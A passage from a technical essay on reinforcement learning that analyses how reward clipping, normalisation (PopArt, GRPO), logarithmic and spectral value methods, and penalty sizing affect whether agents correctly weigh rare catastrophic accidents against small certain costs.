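Van Hasselt and colleagues first tested PopArt on a task with a rare, very large target. A small network read a number in binary and had to output its value. The numbers were random integers from 0 to 1,023, except that every thousandth was 65,535. They compared ordinary training, normalisation without the adjustment to the last layer, and full PopArt. They tuned the step size separately for each method and ran each method 50 times.

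Ordinary training needed a small step size to handle the huge targets, so it learned almost nothing between them. Normalisation alone allowed a step size ten times as large, but the error on small targets jumped after each huge one because the new scale had changed all the other predictions. PopArt used the same larger step size without this problem and did much better. It worked best with a β of about 0.32, which updates the scale very quickly and prevents any normalised target from exceeding 1.5.

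This is good evidence that a network can learn from rare, huge targets without forgetting the ordinary ones. But the input always shows whether the huge target is coming, so the result doesn't tell us about gambles. An agent that faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe gets no such warning, and has to average the catastrophe with the 999 outcomes in which it escapes.

### Atari with the real scores

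On 57 Atari games, van Hasselt and colleagues trained Double DQN, a variant of DQN, with the usual clipping of rewards and errors, with no clipping, and with PopArt instead of clipping. They recorded the typical gradient size in each game. Without clipping, gradient sizes across 95% of the games varied by a factor of more than a million, so no single step size could suit them all. Clipping reduced the range to a factor of almost 10,000. With PopArt, the sizes lay roughly between 1 and 20.

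PopArt scored at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. The median difference was +0.4% and the mean difference +34%, on a scale where 100% is the gap between random and human play. But some games changed a lot. Scores rose sharply in *Gopher* and *Centipede* and fell substantially in *Video Pinball* and *Star Gunner*.

In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the player eats pellets for a few points each and can sometimes eat ghosts for many more. The clipped agent had no reason to prefer a ghost to a pellet. The PopArt agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. This is the clearest sign that restoring the size of rewards changes an agent's behaviour.

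In *Time Pilot*, by contrast, the clipped agent earned more points in the long run because it played more safely and uniformly. It ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, while the PopArt agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly blame the PopArt agent's lower score on the discount factor of 0.99, which makes both agents ignore anything more than a dozen or so seconds away. The PopArt agent may well have been better at maximising the discounted return, but that return was a poor guide to the final score. A designer who restores the true size of a penalty can run into the same problem if the accident comes long after the action that causes it.

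### Where PopArt struggles

Pohlen and colleagues suggest that PopArt did worse than value rescaling in Ape-X DQfD because the agent sees highly rewarding states in human recordings from the start of training. The network may then change catastrophically before μ and σ catch up. That is plausible if β is small, since a normalised target of 100 is still large. However, judging by their equations, they seem to have kept the Huber loss when they switched to PopArt. If so, the comparison didn't test a method that preserves expected values.

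Normalising the targets doesn't remove the Huber loss's bias. If all targets come from the gamble, a threshold of 1 on PopArt's scale corresponds to σ on the original scale, and the break-even probability rises to about 0.01. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines the Huber loss with a different scale, the average absolute reward in memory. The same calculation then gives a break-even probability of about 0.03, which approaches 0.5 if ordinary rewards of about 1 dominate the average. PopArt's guarantee holds only with squared loss or another loss that learns the mean.

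PopArt also seems to help only when rewards are large. Luo trained an actor-critic agent on *Catch* with and without it, using 12 runs per setting. With all rewards multiplied by 1,000, the agent scored 0.996 with PopArt and 0.002 without. At the normal scale, it scored slightly lower with PopArt (0.975 against 0.993). With rewards divided by 1,000, both versions stayed close to random play. A lower limit on σ, which van Hasselt and colleagues suggest for numerical safety, could produce the last result.

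PopArt has a more serious weakness when small and large rewards occur in the same task. In *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning*, Dann and Thangarajah (2021) built a game called *Ponglantis*, in which the agent plays *Pong* until it has scored 10 points and then moves on to *Atlantis*, where rewards are about 1,000 times larger. The PopArt agent made no real progress beyond *Pong*, probably because σ jumped as soon as it reached *Atlantis*, making the errors from *Pong* too small to learn from. It learned reliably only when Dann and Thangarajah divided the *Atlantis* rewards by 100, which left them about 10 times larger than those in *Pong*. A DQN agent with value rescaling could handle rewards about 100 times larger.

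The running example has the same ratio of 1,000. If all targets come from the gamble with *p* = 0.01, σ is about 99.5, and only 0.01 normalised units separate a setback from no loss. With value rescaling, the gap is 0.42. PopArt ranks every gamble correctly, but small errors in the network's output may obscure the difference between a setback and no loss.

This may improve during training, because σ falls as the agent learns to avoid catastrophes and sees fewer of them. The order of events also matters. When Dann and Thangarajah put *Atlantis* first and *Pong* second, all the agents improved steadily. *Ponglantis* was difficult because the agent had to be good at earning small rewards before it could reach the large ones.

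Schaul and colleagues proposed a simpler linear method, return-based scaling, which divides each prediction error by a single number calculated from the rewards and returns. It has no settings to tune. Because the same factor applies to catastrophes and escapes, the average error is still zero at the same value. But the factor can't help with large differences within a task, for the same reason as in PopArt.

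### Splitting rewards by size

Dann and Thangarajah's own solution, spectral reinforcement learning, gives small and large rewards separate outputs. It divides the number line into buckets of width 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and records how full each bucket is. In symbols, component *i* of a reward *r* is

sign(*r*) × clamp((|*r*| − (2ⁱ − 1))/2ⁱ, 0, 1),

where clamp limits the result to between 0 and 1. A setback of −1 fills the first bucket and nothing else, so its components are −1, 0, 0 and so on. A catastrophe of −1,000 fills the first nine buckets, which hold 511 in total, and 95.5% of the tenth, which holds 512.

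The network learns a separate expected return for each component. Multiplying each by the width of its bucket and adding them up gives the ordinary value. This works for gambles because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. A catastrophe with probability *p* contributes −*p* to each of the first nine components and −0.955*p* to the tenth, and the weighted total is −1,000*p*. The break-even probability is therefore 0.001. Dann and Thangarajah prove that when the estimates are stored in a table, the method behaves exactly like Q-learning, the algorithm behind DQN, as long as no reward is too large for the buckets. Their agent, Spectral DQN, has 21 buckets that together hold about 2.1 million, so a loss of ten million would count as about 2.1 million.

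Each component here is in effect a clipped reward, but the components together preserve the full reward, so severity is not lost as it is when individual rewards are clipped. No component's return can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which keeps the network's targets to a manageable size without any compression of the total return.

Spectral DQN did much better than PopArt and value rescaling in *Ponglantis*. In *Exponential Pong*, where each point the player has scored doubles the next reward, the other two agents essentially failed, while Spectral DQN learned to beat the computer comfortably. These results are averages over five runs. Across six ordinary Atari games, Spectral DQN clearly outperformed both methods on *Bowling*, *Chopper Command* and *Video Pinball*, but did worse than value rescaling on *Centipede*.

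The method's success depends on training all components with roughly equal emphasis. When Dann and Thangarajah weighted the errors by bucket width, the agent did worse than DQN with value rescaling in both of the extreme games. But equal emphasis means that training doesn't prioritize accuracy in the components where errors change the value most. An error of 0.01 in the tenth component changes the value by about 5, as much as five setbacks, and the same error in the last component changes it by more than 10,000. DreamerV3's two-hot predictions have a similar weakness.

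Another possible risk appears in *Centipede*, where losing a life brings a stream of small rewards. Since a large reward fills the small buckets as well as the large ones, Dann and Thangarajah suspect that the network learns to associate small buckets with large ones, and so predicts too high a return from dying. The method preserves expected values in the tabular case, but a shared network may still mistake a stream of small rewards for one large reward.

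### Averaging before taking the logarithm

Logarithmic Q-learning keeps the compression and is designed to remove the bias. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli) introduced it to address a problem with low discount factors rather than large rewards. When the discount factor is low, the difference in value between the best action and the next best can be thousands of times smaller far from a reward than close to it. Logarithms make these differences more similar in size, so a network can learn them all.

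To avoid the bias of averaging logarithms, the algorithm first moves its estimate part of the way towards the target on the original scale. For a current estimate Q and a target U, it calculates

Û = Q + β_reg(U − Q)

and then moves the stored logarithm towards the logarithm of Û, using a second step size, β_log. Van Seijen and colleagues use the function ln(x + γᵏ), up to constants, where k sets the smallest value that the agent can represent accurately.

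Negative numbers have no real logarithm, so the agent keeps two value functions. One estimates the expected total gains and the other the expected total losses, both as positive numbers. The agent chooses an action by converting both estimates back to the original scale and subtracting the losses from the gains. This avoids one defect of value rescaling, where a later return of 1,000 changed how the agent weighed an earlier risk. Here the later gain affects only the estimate of gains.

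Van Seijen and colleagues' proof that the values converge to the true optimal values requires β_reg to go to zero. The running example shows why. Suppose the agent estimates the expected loss from the risky action at 1, which is correct for *p* = 0.001. On the original scale, a catastrophe should raise this estimate 999 times as much as an escape lowers it.

With β_reg = 0.1, a catastrophe gives Û = 100.9 and an escape gives Û = 0.9. On the logarithmic scale, with γ = 0.96 and k = 100, the catastrophe pulls the estimate up by 4.60 and the escape pulls it down by 0.10. The ratio of the upward pull to the downward pull is only 44, so the estimate falls. With β_reg = 0.001, the values of Û are 1.999 and 0.999, and the ratio is 695. The ratio rises because a smaller β_reg confines the updates to a shorter stretch of the logarithm, which is closer to a straight line.

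The table gives the break-even probability for different fixed values of β_reg, assuming the agent stores its estimates in a table and β_log is small.

| β_reg | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary averaging of logarithms) | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.022 |
| 0.01 | 0.0041 |
| 0.001 | 0.0014 |
| approaching 0 | 0.001 |

LogDQN, the version for Atari, has a fixed β_reg of 0.1, so the theorem doesn't cover it and the bias remains. At this setting, an agent would accept 22 times the correct risk, about twice the risk it would accept with the value rescaling in Ape-X DQfD.

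Reducing β_reg slows learning unless β_log rises to compensate, because the speed of learning depends on the product of the two step sizes, which is 0.00025 in LogDQN. To keep that speed with β_reg = 0.001, β_log has to rise from 0.0025 to 0.25. If β_reg falls to 0.00025, β_log reaches 1, the logarithm and its inverse cancel, and the method becomes ordinary Q-learning. Removing the bias this way therefore means giving up most of the averaging on the logarithmic scale, which was the purpose of the method.

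LogDQN's results on 55 Atari games don't test this, because the agent clips its rewards, as Dann and Thangarajah point out. They also criticise its discount factor of 0.96. In *Bowling*, the points for a spare arrive so late that an agent with this discount factor does better to knock down nine pins every time. The same discounting reduces a loss 100 steps away to 1.7% of its size, compared with 37% at a discount factor of 0.99.

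### When the outcome sets the scale

A linear scale preserves the ranking of gambles by expected value only if all their outcomes share it. Hessel and colleagues gave each Atari game its own μ and σ, which is harmless because an agent never has to choose between a point in *Pong* and a point in *Atlantis*. Several recent methods calculate the scale from a few outcomes, so a catastrophe among them changes the scale applied to it.

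Raut, Zhao and Moreira (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Public Safety Power Shutoffs Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, trained an agent to switch off power lines that might start wildfires. Line failures bring penalties orders of magnitude larger than ordinary costs. To keep learning stable, they subtracted the mean reward of each simulated 24-hour episode from every reward in it, then divided by the episode's standard deviation. If an episode has one loss and 23 rewards of 0, the loss becomes −4.8 and every other reward becomes +0.21, whether the loss was 1 or 1,000. Real episodes also include everyday costs, so some information about the size of a failure remains.

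The agent nevertheless did well in an extreme wildfire scenario, with 0.20 line failures per episode compared with 1.14 for the better of two conventional planning methods, and its costs were 17% lower. But the planning methods used a wrong model of when lines fail, while the agent trained on the right one, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of the standardisation.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training language models, does something similar. It samples a group of attempts at the same task, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group has 16 attempts at the running example, and eight of them take the risk. If no catastrophe happens, normalisation turns the rewards of −1 and 0 into −1 and +1, a strong push towards the risky action. If one catastrophe happens, its reward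 becomes −3.9 and the other 15 attempts get about +0.26 each. Averaged over the possible numbers of catastrophes, the pushes towards and away from the risky action balance at *p* = 0.16. They would balance at the same *p* if the loss were a million. If the algorithm only subtracted the mean, they would balance at *p* = 0.001.

He, He and colleagues (2026) found this effect in practice in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. They wanted a language model to answer a question only if its chance of being right exceeded a target given in the prompt. A correct answer earns 1, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses more at higher targets, for example 1 at a target of 50% and 9 at 90%. Most groups of attempts contained only one or two different rewards. In a group with two, the normalised rewards depend only on how many attempts got each reward, so the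 size of the penalty has no effect. A model trained this way behaved almost identically at every target.

When He and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation, the model began to respond to the penalty. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions it declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%. However, the full-sized penalties then dominated the gradient. He and colleagues solved this by multiplying all three rewards by a factor that they phased in during training. The factor depends on the target but not on the outcome, so it leaves the best decision unchanged.

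*AlphaBet* (2026) reports a related distortion in language models that forecast events. Its reward is a scoring rule under which honest probabilities score highest on average. Dividing by the group's standard deviation made the forecasts overconfident, but the model picked the right outcome about as often as before. Like compression, the division largely preserved the order of outcomes.

The closest example to a rare accident comes from self-driving cars. In *Plan-R1*, Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to improve a driving model that already imitated human drivers. Nearly 80% of the groups contained no safety violation, and the attempts in them differed mainly in things like comfort. After normalisation by each group's standard deviation, a slightly bumpy ride in one group could count as much as a collision in another, and training drifted towards comfort. Tang and colleagues replaced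 the standard deviation with one fixed constant for all groups, and report that safety then kept improving even when violations had become rare. However, any collision cancels the reward for that step, whether it is a scrape or a fatal crash.

Multiplying rewards by a fixed constant is the simplest rescaling that keeps expected values, if the designer can find a suitable constant. *ARROW* (2026), which trains one agent on a series of Atari games, chooses a constant for each game from earlier runs on that game alone. The constants range from 0.001 in *Crazy Climber* to 1 in *Boxing*. If a task has rare catastrophes, earlier runs may not include the worst loss, and a constant chosen without it can leave the network with a target far larger than any it has trained on.

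## How large a penalty must remain for the safe choice to win

Much of the lost severity may not matter. If an agent can drive either around a pedestrian or into one, the collision penalty only has to be large enough to make it drive around. The agent doesn't have to learn whether the collision is ten or a thousand times as bad as a scratched bumper.

We can write this as an inequality. Let *g* be the task reward that the agent gains by taking a risk, *p* the probability of catastrophe that the risk adds, and *L* the size of the penalty after every transform. The safe action wins when *pL* > *g*. (If the transform also changes the gain, *g* is the transformed gain.)

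Suppose a shortcut saves the delivery van time worth 0.05 but causes a collision with probability *p*. The collision penalty is 1,000, which clipping reduces to 1. If *p* = 0.1, the clipped penalty lowers the shortcut's expected return by 0.1, so the agent correctly takes the long way round. If *p* = 0.01, it lowers the expected return by only 0.01, so the agent takes the shortcut, even though the expected loss under the original penalty is 10, which is 200 times the gain.

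Sometimes a penalty of zero is enough. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) trains a driving agent with rewards between 0 and 1 and a large penalty for collisions. The agent also learned to drive safely without the penalty, as long as it received no reward after a collision. Losing future reward was enough to deter it, as it can be when a catastrophe ends the episode.

### Certain accidents need modest penalties

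Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, worked out how large the penalty must be when nothing happens by chance. In their setting, an unsafe choice leads to an accident within *H* steps, and the agent then receives −*L* on every step forever. At best, it earns the highest reward, r_max, until the accident. A safe course earns at least the lowest reward, r_min, on every step. The safe course always wins if

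*L* > (r_max − r_min)/γ^*H* − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and *H* = 10, *L* only has to exceed 0.11, so the safe choice still wins after clipping at −1. With rewards between −1 and 1, *L* has to exceed 1.21. If clipping reduces *L* to 1, an agent whose only safe route brings −1 on every step gets a higher return by earning 1 for ten steps and then crashing.

These penalties are small because they repeat forever. To give the same guarantee, a single penalty at the moment of the accident would have to be a hundred times as large, about 11 or 121, and clipping would reduce it to 1.

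The penalty must be much larger still when the catastrophe is unlikely rather than certain. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) gives the example of a car learning to overtake, where a manoeuvre without an accident has a return between −1 and 1. The penalty for an accident has to be much larger than 1/*p* to keep the probability of an accident below *p*. If the tolerable probability is one in a billion, the penalty has to be well over a billion, which is outside the range of DreamerV3's grid.

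A penalty of that size is also very hard to learn from. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that the variance of the return grows roughly as *p*, the probability of an accident, times the square of the penalty. If that probability is one in a billion, a penalty of a billion gives a variance of about a billion, and the agent needs a billion attempts on average to see an accident. They therefore take safety out of the learned part of the system. The agent learns what to aim for, such as a speed or which cars to let pass, and a planner that doesn't learn finds a path under fixed safety rules.

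### The Minmax penalty

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) look for the smallest penalty that makes every optimal policy safe, whatever the other rewards in the task. They call this the Minmax penalty, and they call a policy safe if it makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as low as the environment allows.

The simplest example has four states. From the start, one action leads to an unsafe state in one step, and the other leads to the goal in two. Every step has a reward of −1. If entering the unsafe state also gives −1, the agent does best to end the episode there, because walking to the goal gives a total reward of −2. It walks to the goal only if the penalty for entering the unsafe state is larger than 2.

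The required penalty grows when actions are unreliable. Nangue Tasse and colleagues describe an environment by two numbers. The diameter, *D*, is the longest time that the agent can expect to take to reach an end state. The controllability, *C*, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. Their formula for the Minmax penalty is

min{r_min, (r_min − r_max) × *D*/*C*}.

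In the example, *D* is 2 and the rewards lie between −1 and 0. Suppose, with some probability, the first action has the opposite effect and the step to the goal fails. The table shows the penalty size the formula gives and the size this task needs, calculated by comparing the expected returns of the two policies.

| Probability of failure | Controllability | Penalty from the formula | Penalty this task needs |
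|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 10 | 2.7 |

*ROSARL* presents the formula as exact, but the last column shows that a smaller penalty can be enough. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) revised the theory in a poster also called *ROSARL*. Diameter and controllability now give only bounds on the Minmax penalty, and calculating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general.

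Every penalty in the table is larger than 1, so if the algorithm clips rewards at −1, no penalty the designer chooses will make this agent safe. Dividing all rewards by 10 first would solve the problem under the 2015 clipping rule, because a clipped penalty of 1 then equals 10 on the original scale.

An agent usually doesn't know its environment's diameter or controllability, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues estimate the penalty during training. Their algorithm records the lowest and highest rewards and value estimates so far. When the agent enters an unsafe state, the algorithm replaces the reward with the lowest value estimate minus the highest, or with the lowest reward if that is worse. Accidents lower some value estimates, so the penalty tends to grow until the agent avoids accidents. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) uses only the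 difference between the highest and lowest value estimates and adds no settings to tune.

The first test of the 2023 method used a small grid with a patch of lava, where the agent lost 0.1 for each step and earned 1 for reaching the goal. The learned penalties ranged from about 1.25 to 2.75, all outside the range that clipping allows. They were larger when the agent slipped more often.

In a harder task, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without touching any hazards. A collision ended the episode with a reward of −1, the same value that clipping would give any larger penalty. TRPO, a standard algorithm, continued to fail relatively often with this penalty. It failed far less often with the learned penalty, but earned lower returns. The two agents differed only in the size of the penalty, so a penalty of 1 was evidently too small here. When collisions did not end the episode, the learned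 penalty still reduced collisions, but the robot struggled to do its task.

### Can a larger penalty make up for compression?

A designer who knows the algorithm compresses losses could start with a larger penalty. The table gives the smallest catastrophe penalty that makes the agent prefer a guaranteed setback of −1, assuming it learns the average of its compressed targets perfectly.

| Chance of catastrophe | No compression | R2D2's h | Logarithm | Clipping |
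|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 25 | 1,023 | impossible |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1,670 | about 10³⁰ | impossible |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 100,000 | about 10³⁰¹ | impossible |

With h, a large enough penalty is feasible. With a logarithm, it quickly becomes impractical, because the penalty has to double each time 1/*p* rises by one. The logarithm column applies to DQfD and to any critic that averages symlog values. The grid in the 2023 version of DreamerV3 ends at 485 million, so if the agent relies on the critic alone, no penalty can make the safe choice win when the probability of an accident is below about 3.5%.

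An inflated penalty also makes the agent too cautious in some other situations. Suppose the designer sets it to 100,000 so that R2D2 treats a one-in-a-thousand accident correctly. If the van will also collect another 100,000 in later rewards whether or not it has an accident, the accident still counts for 415 after compression, but the setback shrinks from 0.42 to 0.0026. The agent then refuses any risk above about 0.000006, when the correct threshold is 0.001.

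Very large penalties can make an agent less safe. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) searched for the right penalty in simulations of cars and a chemical plant, starting at 100 and doubling it until the rate of safe runs began to fall.

### When every option carries a risk

The argument that a penalty only needs to be large enough for the safe choice to win assumes that a safe action exists. Suppose the van's brakes fail and the agent has two options. Steering left has a 20% chance of hitting a parked car, with a penalty of 20. Steering right has a 5% chance of hitting a pedestrian, with a penalty of 1,000. The expected losses are 4 and 50, so the agent should steer left.

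After clipping, the expected loss is 0.2 for the safe choice and 0.05 for steering towards the pedestrian, so the agent steers towards the pedestrian. It does the same if the algorithm takes the logarithm of each reward, which makes the losses 0.61 and 0.35. With R2D2's h, the losses are 0.72 and 1.58, so the agent makes the safe choice, though by a much smaller margin than with the original rewards.

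The Minmax penalty doesn't help either, because it gives every unsafe state the same penalty, so the agent minimises the total probability of an accident. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that breaking a vase is less unsafe than hitting a baby. They suggest multiplying the penalty by a weight for each kind of accident. But a weight below 1 could make the penalty for a minor accident too small to prevent it, so the designer might have to raise the penalty for serious accidents instead.

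Such conflicts can occur even when the brakes work. *Multi-Constraint Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) points out that safety requirements in driving can conflict, and gives avoiding a collision and keeping a buffer as two simple requirements. If the van has to enter one car's buffer to avoid hitting another, the agent has to know whether the collision or the buffer violation is worse.

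### Agents that kept causing catastrophes

Even a sufficient penalty may not stop catastrophes during training. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) designated one event in each of three Atari games as a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, shooting one's own barriers in *Space Invaders*, and dying on the first level in *Road Runner*.

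In the main method, a human watched the agent for about four hours and blocked every catastrophic action. A classifier trained on the human's decisions then took over. A comparison agent received a penalty for each catastrophe, but nobody blocked its actions after the first phase. The penalty made catastrophes much rarer, but their rate didn't seem to be falling to zero in any of the games.

Clipping can't explain this result in *Pong* or *Road Runner*, because the agents there learned from unclipped rewards. Saunders and colleagues also made the penalties larger than the agents' best return, by 46 in *Pong* and by 15,000 in *Road Runner*, so no later reward could have made a catastrophe worthwhile.

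For *Pong*, they traced the problem to forgetting. Once an agent avoids catastrophes, it gets almost no new examples of them, while updates from ordinary play keep changing the network. They counted how often the supervised agent attempted a catastrophe after it had mastered the game:

| Choice of action | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Random, following the learned probabilities | 0.012 per episode | 0.003 per episode |
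| Always the most probable action | 0.079 per episode | 0 |

Removing the randomness alone didn't help, but switching off learning did. While the agent was learning, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. Saunders and colleagues did not repeat this test in *Road Runner*, so the cause there is less clear.

The *Space Invaders* agent was a DQN with clipped rewards, so, as the researchers note, the penalty couldn't exceed the return. Clipping may have contributed to the catastrophes. But a penalty of 1 may also have been enough, since the agent didn't seem to use the one strategy that makes shooting the barriers worthwhile. The agent also acted at random on 1% of steps even late in training, which would cause some catastrophes under any penalty.

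Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, found forgetting in an even simpler task. A player walks on a hill and receives a reward equal to its height, between 0 and 1. Going over the edge ends the episode. A DQN agent quickly learned to stay near the top, but after more training it always walked uphill and fell off. Clipping would leave these rewards unchanged, so it can't have caused the forgetting.

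The remedy is a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a few steps. Half of its training examples always come from a store of dangerous states, so it doesn't forget them. The algorithm multiplies the estimated probability by a constant, the fear factor, and subtracts the result from the DQN agent's target.

Intrinsic fear subtracts its penalty after the reward enters the target, so reward clipping doesn't limit the penalty. The fear factor for the hill was 40, and a penalty of that size in the reward would have been clipped to 1. With intrinsic fear, the agents stopped falling off the hill within 14 runs. Replaying catastrophes more often, without a fear model, didn't help.

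On Atari, Lipton and colleagues counted every lost life as a catastrophe and used a fear factor of only 0.5. Their agent scored higher than an ordinary DQN agent in both *Asteroids* and *Seaquest*. It died less often in *Asteroids* but about as often in *Seaquest*, where they suspect it was trading lives for points. The penalties leading up to a death total about 3 at most, so a few extra rewards of 1 would make that trade worthwhile. If so, the agent kept dying in *Seaquest* because the penalty was too small, not because it forgot the danger.

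### What a designer can check before training

A designer can calculate the break-even probability in a few minutes by following the smallest certain cost and the penalty for each kind of accident through every step from the environment to the agent's choice. These steps include any scaling, clipping or compression, the loss function, the replay method and the conversion of the network's output back into a value. Leaving out a step can change the result greatly. For Ape-X DQfD, the break-even probability is 0.0104 after value rescaling but 0.30 once we include the Huber loss.

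The designer can then test the calculation by training the agent in a tiny environment with accidents of several sizes. The table shows where an agent trained with squared loss should switch from the risky action to a guaranteed setback of −1.

| Penalty for the accident | Correct | R2D2's h | Logarithm | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.045 | 0.15 | 1 |
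| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0038 | 0.075 | 1 |

If the measured switching points lie closer together than in the second column, the agent has lost some of the information about severity. The accidents have to be random and rare, because value rescaling handles losses that are sure to happen perfectly. The test is also worth repeating with a large later reward, which changes the agent's attitude to risk under h, and with choices between two accidents, as in the failed-brakes example.

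The designer should also keep training long after the agent has learned the safe choice, then switch off learning and exploration, as Saunders and colleagues did. If the catastrophes come and go during training and stop when learning does, forgetting is the likely cause. An agent that steadily prefers the risky action even with learning off probably has the wrong values, and the designer should look for a transform that shrinks the penalty.

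### A separate signal for costs

Constrained reinforcement learning records accidents as a cost separate from the reward, and the agent maximises its reward while keeping the expected total cost below a limit. Many algorithms do this with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on the cost that rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. The algorithm therefore searches for a sufficient penalty by itself, and clipping the rewards doesn't affect the costs.

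Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, criticize Lagrangian methods for requiring intricate reward engineering and tuning, and propose value functions with separate thresholds for rewards and penalties. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) mentions that relying on reward shaping alone is appealing because many algorithms already exist for problems without constraints.

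A cost signal kept separate from the reward can also fail to reflect severity. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) adds costs and a cost critic to DreamerV3. In its driving test, the cost is 1 for any collision or for leaving the road, so a scrape counts as much as a fatal crash before the algorithm compresses anything.

The cost critic then averages symlog values, as the 2023 version of DreamerV3 did. If every episode contains at most one cost of 1, the critic underestimates the expected cost by at most 31%. Suppose instead that a designer assigns a cost of 1,000 to a catastrophe with a probability of 0.01. The expected cost is 10, well above the limit of 2 that Huang and colleagues used in most of their tests, but the critic would estimate it at 0.07.

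In one variant of SafeDreamer, the multiplier depends on the costs that actually occur, so it rises if the critic underestimates them. This helps until the multiplier reaches the cap of 0.1 that Huang and colleagues set. But the critic still values a guaranteed cost of 1 at 1 and the rare catastrophe at 0.07, and the multiplier can't correct that order because it scales all costs equally. Another variant adjusts the multiplier using imagined costs and the critic's estimates, so a critic that underestimates costs can also keep the multiplier too low.

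SafeDreamer still did well when costs were 0 or 1. In a racing game where each step with a skidding wheel cost 1, its average cost per episode was 0.04, compared with 580 for DreamerV3, and the two earned almost the same reward. These tests don't show the bias because they contain no rare cost of 1,000.

The method doesn't need this compression. *FOSP* (2024), a related agent that also predicts costs with a world model, trains its estimate of long-term cost with squared error, which gives the correct average if the targets are on the original scale. SafeDreamer's critic could keep its grid and average the original values, as DreamerV3 has done since 2024. It would then estimate the expected cost of the catastrophe at 10, and the agent would detect that the risk exceeds the limit.
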